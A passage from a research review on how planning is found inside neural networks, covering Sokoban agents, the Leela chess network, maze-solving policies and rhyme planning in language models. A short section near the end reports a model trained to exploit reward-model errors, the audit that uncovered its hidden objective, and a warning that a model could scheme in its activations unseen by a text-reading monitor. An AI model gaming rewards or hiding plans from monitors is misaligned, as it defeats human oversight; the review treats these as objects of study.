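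An improvement with time does not prove that the objective is right, because a wrong objective may still rank the two plans the same way as the reward. For example, an objective with no step cost still ranks a solution above a dead end, so a network with that objective would also solve more levels with more time to search. To find the missing step cost, a researcher has to compare solutions to levels that the network solves either way. With six thinking steps, the return rose on 19 percent of all levels, fell on 5 percent and stayed the same on 50 percent. Even this doesn't show a preference for short routes, because thinking steps carry no penalty and replace some of the steps the network would otherwise spend walking in circles. Counting only the steps after the first push would be a fairer comparison.

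It is best to try a range of thinking times. The solve rate drops slightly beyond 16 steps. The network solved one larger level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed 128 to solve another. The number of states A* has to expand is only weakly related to the number of steps the network needs, so it is a poor guide to how long to wait.

A network's output can stabilize before its search has finished. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) trained a network that repeats the same block of layers until its move probabilities stop changing much, up to 16 passes. In solved Sokoban levels, the average number of passes rose from about 6 to more than 10 as the number of pushes still needed rose from 1 to 19. In failed levels, the two numbers had no meaningful relation, so the network could apparently settle on a move without doing the computation the position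 required. The extra passes also helped mostly with nearby decisions. Between the first pass and the sixteenth, a probe's accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent for the next push, but only from 27 to 30 percent for the sixteenth push.

An incomplete plan at the first move isn't necessarily a fault either, because the plan only has to be ready before the first push that the agent can't undo. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared Sokoban agents with two and four layers in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. The two-layer agent started with a less complete plan but caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well.

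Thinking steps can also fail to help when the network had too little computation during training. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on some problems the best policy with limited computation matches the optimum on every training task but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. They explain that such a policy learns heuristics because it can't carry out the correct algorithm. Its failures would look like those of a bad heuristic, and in a sense they are, but the limit on computation causes them. One can test for this by training a second network with the same number of parameters but more computation per move, then comparing the two on longer tasks.

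### Deliberate delay

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it circles to gain time for planning. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. If they are right, the circling is not evidence that the network ignores the penalty.

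To see what happens to the plan during a cycle, the researchers paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the network was not circling. On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 of 51 percent at the start of cycles, compared with 68 percent at the matched steps. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37. But the researchers matched the steps by time, not by the quality of the plan, and a worse plan has more room to improve, so the difference in speed is weak evidence on its own.

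Replacing the cycles with thinking steps gives stronger evidence. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the cycles in the first five steps. In another test, the researchers waited until the network was about to circle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the training levels. *Pacing outside the box* reports that 82 percent of cycles disappeared when the network first had an equal amount of thinking time. The remaining cycles may be accidental.

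The researchers also trained new networks that could stand still. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. Networks with a lower waiting penalty waited more, but the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. The networks had replaced circling with a less penalized form of delay. Their solve rates ranged from 60 to 70 percent, which the researchers describe as similar, although a ten-point difference is not negligible.

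A policy that fully accounts for the penalty on extra steps may still circle if this prevents a failure. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the four boxes reach their targets at steps 8, 15, 22 and 30. With the training discount of 0.97, circling for six steps first lowers the return from 4.5 to 3.2. If the network would otherwise trap the fourth box and wander until a 120-step limit, its return without circling would be −1.3, so circling that rescues the level raises the return by 4.5. If the network would solve all the other levels anyway, circling on every level raises the average return when it rescues more than about 23 percent of them. Six thinking steps rescued only about 7 percent of medium-difficulty levels, so circling on every level would lower the average return. Circling when the plan is poor can still raise it, and the low F1 at the start of cycles suggests that the network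 does roughly this.

Pacing is therefore not evidence that the network ignores step cost. The waiting experiment doesn't prove that the network represents step cost internally either, because training can respond to step cost without producing such a representation. The longer-path experiment is still the better evidence about what determines how the network ranks routes. If the agent wasted steps in a particular level, such as the one where it turned back after three steps, a researcher can rerun that level with thinking steps and see whether the detour disappears.

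### Plans that fade with distance

Zigzag levels make boxes pass through a series of long lanes. In levels larger than 15 × 15, activation in the DRC's path channels fades before the path is complete. The network pushes boxes through some of the lanes but never finds the rest of the path, however many thinking steps it gets, so lack of time doesn't explain the failure. A wrong objective is also a less likely cause, because only the distance changes with the size of the level.

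A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive the fading is to the size of the weights. If each extension passes on 85 percent of the signal's strength, only 9 percent remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 102 percent, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 119 percent, and after 15 squares the signal is nearly 14 times its original strength. The real network limits the size of activations, but the balance between fading and runaway growth is similar.

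In their later work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that scaling the hidden-state weights by 1.2, the repair that extended success on zigzag levels to 25 × 25, also helped on larger versions of the dead-end level. The original network solved that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40, while the scaled network solved it at sizes up to 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop and could no longer back out of it, while activations elsewhere changed rapidly and at random. (The main text of the paper credits the factor of 1.4 with solving a 40 × 40 level, but the appendix attributes this to 1.2.)

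Failures on large boards could also come from the step that turns the plan into a move. On larger boards, a small probe replaces the network's final block. The probe chose the same move as the original block only 77.9 percent of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so a good plan could still produce a wrong move. The fading in the path channels shows that the plan itself was failing in these levels, and it is worth checking the channels in the same way when a new failure appears on a large board.

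### What a successful repair shows

Changing one part of a network can fix its plan even when the fault is in another part. The same can happen in a hand-designed planner. In the small graph used earlier, the overestimate h(A) = 7 makes A* return the route through B. Raising the cost of the step from S to B from 2 to 6 makes f(B) equal to 9, so A* expands A first and returns the correct route. The heuristic still contains its error, and the cost table now contains one too.

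Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem in a language model. The best possible edits to its internal representations at random locations could produce the desired behaviour as well as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

The DRC repair is better evidence than that, because the researchers scaled the weights by a single number, did not search for an optimal edit, and chose which weights to scale based on an explanation of how paths grow. They also tried scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, and neither worked as well. After the repair, the path channels held their activation for longer, as the explanation predicts. These results make it likely that weak signals limited the plan's length.

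These results do not show that the original weights were faulty in any broader sense. Training used only 10 × 10 boards, where the weights were strong enough. The scaled weights also have several functions, including a role in the competition between directions, so scaling them could change which of two complete routes wins. To rule this out, a researcher could check that the scaled network still makes the same choices between routes on ordinary boards, and scale random sets of weights of the same size as a control.

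### A faulty world model or an impossible task

A planner with a faulty world model can search well, rank plans correctly and still fail, because its actions don't have the effects it predicts. If the planner outputs its predictions, an engineer can run the plan in a simulator and find the first step where the predicted state differs from the simulator's. In the DRC, the nearest equivalent is checking whether the path channels show a push that the rules forbid, such as one through a wall.

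Checking each box's path separately is not enough. In the level where the DRC keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, it places one box, removes it to make room for the other, and starts again. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic failure of planners that work on one subgoal at a time without interleaving the steps for different subgoals. Each box's path may be legal by itself, but simulating the two paths one after the other would expose the conflict.

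When an agent fails outright, the task may be impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes impossible tasks from agent errors without looking inside the agent. It generates varied environments and tasks, then gives each task to an independent search program. The program can take the same actions as the agent and try them in a simulator, but it doesn't use the agent's model or reward. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the program solves the task, and to the environment if the program finds that no plan exists.

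The researchers tested normal agents and agents deliberately given incomplete information about the state, an incomplete reward function, or both. The table gives averages per 10,000 generated tasks, and its last four columns count failures on tasks that the search program solved.

| Domain | Solvable | Judged impossible | Normal agent | Missing state information | Incomplete reward | Both defects |
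|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava grid | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

In the lava grid, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, the normal agent failed more than two-thirds of the tasks, but every task it failed was impossible. A tester who looked only at the failure rate would have tried to repair an agent that was working correctly.

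The same row shows the method's main limit for diagnosing planners. An agent that can't see lava (a faulty model) and an agent whose reward has no penalty for lava (a faulty objective) failed equally often, so counting failures can't distinguish the two faults. Mehta and colleagues say they deliberately did not design AIProbe to locate the faulty part, since they consider the broader diagnosis a prerequisite. A low failure count can also mislead. In collision avoidance, the defective agents failed less often than the normal one because they flew faster and so avoided some collisions.

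The verdict also depends on the search program. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, which should count as undecided. In a comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per task, it classified 817 tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search established this for only 20 and ran out of time on 8,569. The program samples action sequences up to a maximum depth, so it can miss a plan that exists. AIProbe also can't identify the cause of a bad plan when the same actions may have different results, and it accepts any plan that reaches the goal, so it doesn't detect needlessly long ones.

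### Choices without an explanation, and a table of causes

Some of the DRC's choices don't fit any of these causes yet. For example, it sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, which can save walking, and sometimes changes its plan when the agent or an obstacle moves by one square. It would be premature to attribute these choices to the heuristic or the objective until someone finds the mechanism. A useful start would be to compare two levels that differ by one square and find the first channel whose activity differs by more than the altered square can explain.

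| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test in a network | Equivalent check in a hand-designed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan improves with more time | Unfinished search | Repeat the first observation for various numbers of steps | Raise the time or expansion limit |
| The agent circles early without touching a box | Delay to gain computing time | Replace each circle with as many thinking steps | See whether the controller issues idle moves while the search is running |
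| Failure begins at a certain distance and more time doesn't help | Fading plan | Lengthen the route alone and measure activation along it | Look for a depth or memory limit |
| The plan contains a forbidden move, or paths that conflict | Faulty world model | Simulate the decoded paths in order | Compare predicted and actual states after each action |
| The agent never reaches the goal | Possibly an impossible task | Run an independent search from the same state | Run a complete planner or prove that no plan exists |
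| An irrelevant change of one square alters the plan | Unknown in the DRC | None yet; trace where activity first differs | Change the order in which the search breaks ties |
| A worse plan wins although a better one is complete | Ranking that disagrees with the reward | Change the ranking quantity while both plans are available | Score both plans with the planner's objective |

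## Chess, maze and language models: how far the methods carry

The Sokoban findings come from small networks that represent their plans on a map of the board. To diagnose a bad plan in another network, researchers need to find the plan, whatever ranks it against alternatives, and any objective separate from both. They have found plans in several other kinds of network and have partial evidence about what ranks them, but none of the studies below has found a separate objective inside a network that plans.

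| Network | Plan | What ranks the plans | Separate objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, a chess network | Future moves in one line of play, sometimes in two | Partly known: late layers favour safe moves | Not found |
| Maze network that looks for cheese | Nobody has decoded one | Partly known: distances to the cheese and to a corner | Not found; edits mainly change where the cheese seems to be |
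| Maze network that fills dead ends | The route it draws | Apparently nothing, since it keeps every open route | Not found |
| Language models writing rhymes | The rhyming word, in some models | Unknown | Not found |
| Language model trained to have a hidden objective | Not the subject of the study | Not the subject of the study | Auditors identified it, but not as part of a planner |

### Future moves in a chess network

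Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program. Like AlphaZero, it uses a network to suggest moves and a separate search to check them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. It still earns a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site.

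Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each item in its input and passes information between items through components called attention heads. In Leela the items are the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a move in the numbers stored for the squares it involves.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, about 22,500 in all. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

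To find where the network stores information about the third move, they used activation patching. They first altered a small detail of the position, choosing one that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position again, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made the winning move less likely, that square held information the network needed.

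In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average. This would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect of any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55.

This information has to reach the first move before it can influence the choice. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the target square of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all the head's other weights to zero.

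Other heads link squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. The network therefore seems to use what the piece could do from that square. A probe also identified the third move's target square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

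These experiments followed one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't show whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if the two lines compete. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit of what a probe could detect.

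The opponent's replies are a weak point in the evidence. A chess search judges a line by the opponent's best reply, yet patching the squares of these replies had no significant direct effect, even though probes could read them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

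In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation down into simpler features and found the 100 that most affected each candidate move's probability. The sets for the network's top two moves shared only 7 percent of their combined features, and 1.6 percent when the network clearly preferred one move. Leela therefore seems to work on its candidates largely in parallel and compare their scores at the end.

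### Why future moves don't reveal the standard

None of this shows which criterion the network uses to rank lines. One chess network might rank them by how much they raise its chance of winning, a second by how quickly they lead to mate, and a third by whether they end in an attack on the king. In the puzzle above, all three would give up the knight and would need to represent the rook's move to h4. A probe would find that move in each network, and patching h4 would make the sacrifice less likely in each.

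The puzzles were also selected to have one clearly winning line that Leela finds, so most plausible standards for ranking lines would favor the same one. Patching a square also can't show which of several things the square encodes. The patch may change whether the third move is possible, whether it gives mate, or how highly the network rates the result, and any of these could lower the log odds. To learn how the network ranks lines, researchers need positions where it represents a winning line but plays something else.

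### Winning moves that the network finds and rejects

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off what a chess network's later layers add, to read which move it would choose if it stopped after any given layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 difficult ones.

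Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Cutting the same attention weight in layer 12 again made the winning move less likely. But 87 percent of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead.

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, estimates the result of the game, so we can apply the two-plan test. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network preferred. If we take the estimate as the objective, then in these puzzles the objective ranks the two moves correctly and the fault is in how the network selects its move. A network's value estimate can disagree with its choices, as with the CoinRun agent.

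The training objective doesn't explain this error either. Leela's policy is trained to predict how often a search will visit each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1 percent of its visits went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play that move.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes two ways in which Leela's training is a poor match for playing without search. The policy learns to imitate a search, and it learns from games played with search, which reach different positions from games played without it. The paper presents the rejected winning moves as an example of the first mismatch. But the 93.1 percent figure suggests the second, because the search would have set the right target and positions like these probably never came up in training.

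Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to play safe. They scored each layer's preferred moves on features such as king safety, taken from an older version of Stockfish, and found that the late layers shifted away from attacking moves. They then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

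But the change may do more than remove an override. On 10,000 general puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It solved 34 percent of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, and the published percentages imply that these make up almost half of the 519. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices or checks, so a network pushed towards aggression will find some of them even if it hasn't worked them out. A fairer test would include as many positions where the tempting attack loses as where it wins.

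Whether this caution counts as a heuristic depends on which system we are diagnosing. In the full program, the policy is a heuristic by design, like AlphaZero's prior. With enough search, the program finds the winning moves in forgotten puzzles, but the last layer's preference slows it down. Without search, the same preference determines the move, contrary to the program's own estimate of the result. This closely fits the description of heuristic-objective confusion.

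The case is less clear for the network alone, because its intermediate layers rank a different move first, but nobody has shown that their rankings reflect a different criterion. Taking the move from one layer earlier wouldn't be a good fix, because it lowers the network's playing strength by about 600 rating points.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure. In one position, Leela gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranked a more cautious pawn capture higher. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 percent. Suppressing a feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6 percent.

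They attribute the hesitation to too much emphasis on defence. But their two tests of the intermediate steps, on features for queen exchanges and for threats from enemy rooks and queens, each changed the probabilities by less than 4 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Suppressing the pawn detector may also have changed how the network represents the board without changing how it evaluates moves.

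### A maze network that looks for cheese

The most direct attempt to edit a network's goal has the same ambiguity. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese that was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for it and sometimes for the top-right corner.

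Three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes separate, which seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. Only the number of steps affects the discounted reward, so the straight-line distance appears to work as a heuristic.

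About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision point in 40 percent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

Raising one activation in one channel at a chosen location could also redirect the agent. With this edit, the average probability per step of following the direct path to that location was 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

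Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they could equally be the network's perception of its target. One of their experiments supports this reading. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector during a run, the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding an extra copy of the vector did not strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the cheese.

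If the vector encoded how much the network values cheese, we would expect doubling it to have some effect, unless that value was already at its maximum. The vector also worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, as we would expect if it encoded where the cheese is.

A second vector, for the top-right corner, is more like a goal. Mini and colleagues computed it by comparing a maze with an open path to the extreme corner with one that has no such path. Adding the vector drew the agent to the corner, and they suggest that it raises the corner's priority. But it could instead represent only that the path exists, and subtracting it did not keep the agent away from the corner.

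Measuring a trade-off would help to distinguish these interpretations. Researchers could activate the cheese channels at a fixed location, vary the strength, and record how many extra steps the agent will walk to reach that location instead of going to the corner. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, the number of extra steps should level off at roughly what the agent will walk for real cheese. If they also set the cheese's value, stronger activation should produce longer detours.

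The study examined how the network chooses between two destinations, but did not decode a sequence of future steps. It therefore provides some evidence about ranking, but does not show that the network has plans that it could rank.

### A maze network with no way to choose a route

By contrast, the recurrent network that fills dead ends draws a complete route but seems unable to rank one route against another. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested such a network, trained only on 9 × 9 mazes without loops. Given 3,000 iterations, it solved every loop-free test maze up to 99 × 99, as long as the starting square was a dead end.

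The network's method can fail on mazes with loops. Suppose a corridor splits into branches of 3 and 9 squares that join again before the exit. Neither branch contains a dead end, so dead-end filling wrongly leaves both in the answer. The network made the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, its output matched that of a dead-end-filling program 98.8 percent of the time. Running it for more than 30 iterations on small mazes with loops did not help, so lack of time wasn't the cause.

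The network does not always match dead-end filling. When the starting square could have several open neighbours, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Training with even a few loops made the network much better at mazes with loops but worse at scaling to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could no longer identify a clear algorithm.

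One suggested explanation for the failures is goal misgeneralization. A simpler one is that the network learned only a pruning rule, because its training mazes never contained a longer route to reject. Editing the marks that spread from dead ends would then change this pruning heuristic but not the agent's target.

tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, planned a related test for transformers that solve mazes. They proposed training on mazes with a single route and then checking whether the network finds the shortest path when there are several. They also warned that sophisticated search and crude heuristics can be hard to tell apart.

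### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, but it may select a later word in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

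Without such evidence, a rhyme doesn't show planning, because the model might write most of the line and look for a suitable word only at the end. Studies from 2026 have tested other models:

- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on simple sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is a/an…", where choosing "an" requires anticipating "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. In couplets, even these showed little planning at the start of the line.
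- *What's the plan?* (2026) steered models with the average difference between two sets of activations. This changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. Signs of planning increased with model size and with training to follow instructions.
- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in open models and did not find one. Adding a feature for a chosen word throughout the second line never changed the rhyme. In 1,540 of the 1,545 lines where the word appeared, it was the first word.

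The negative result doesn't refute the others, because its method may have missed the features that hold a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* selected features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from a particular completion to find the features behind it. The plan may also have been at a different position in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) ran steering experiments on open models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that most of them keep this information at the last word of the first line, not at the line break. Like the work on the Sokoban probes, the paper distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that the model uses.

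We can learn little from the rhyme studies about how the model ranks candidate words. "Rabbit" and "habit" seem to compete, and suppressing one leads the model to use the other, much as one path suppresses another in the Sokoban network. But we don't know why "rabbit" was stronger. It may have made a better rhyme, made more sense after a line about a carrot, or been the more common continuation. Researchers could write couplets in which the best rhyme, the most sensible word and the most common continuation differ, then test which features determine the model's choice.

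### Written plans and hidden objectives

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may contain a plan. A written plan is easier to study than one in the activations, because anyone can read and change it. If a researcher changes a step and the answer changes accordingly, the model is using the written plan. If the answer stays the same, something else probably determined it.

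The text may also leave out the plan that matters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* warns that a model planning in its activations could scheme without alerting a monitor that reads only its text. Sandmann and colleagues cite language-model studies in which researchers could read the right answer from intermediate layers, but later layers replaced it because of false examples or a tendency to agree with the user. A written explanation of the final answer might not mention the earlier one.

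It is also hard to read a model's objective from its text. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that manual analysis of reasoning logs is highly subjective. A written plan also rarely includes the full standard used to choose it. For example, "take the shorter route" doesn't show how much risk the model would accept to save a step.

The clearest test of whether people can uncover an objective is Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The language model also began to exploit errors that this training had not rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

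Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using a mixture of interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only interact with the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that auditors with enough access can identify an unwanted objective. It is weaker evidence about planners, because the teams did not need to find competing plans or the quantity that ranks them. The training data also described the reward models' errors in words, so the teams could search for those descriptions. There are no such descriptions in the training data of a network that develops an objective through trial and error, such as a Sokoban agent.

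### Whether anyone can read a goal from weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal leaves any recognizable trace in a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two synthetic classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that so many different sets of weights can implement the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

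In a network with more than one layer, different weights can compute the same function. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do −1 and −6. Larger networks have far more equivalent settings, and a classifier given only the raw weights has to learn that they are equivalent.

But the classifiers' failure doesn't show that the information is missing. The weights determine how a network responds to every input, so running each network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned. The networks also only sorted points into classes and had no plans to compare, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks that plan.

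Interventions on activations test a different claim, one about a single network, so they don't require a code that a thousand networks share. Researchers identify a quantity in the network, predict how changing it will affect the network's behaviour, and check the prediction. The single attention weight in Leela and the cheese channels both passed such tests. Separately trained networks can also be alike, as the five Sokoban networks were, probably because their design ties activations to squares of the board.

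The objection is stronger against the names that researchers give to what they find. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Mini and colleagues' agent could be like that mouse. Editing its channels would redirect it equally well whether they track cheese or yellow pixels. Putting other yellow objects and cheese of another colour in the maze would show which one the channels track.
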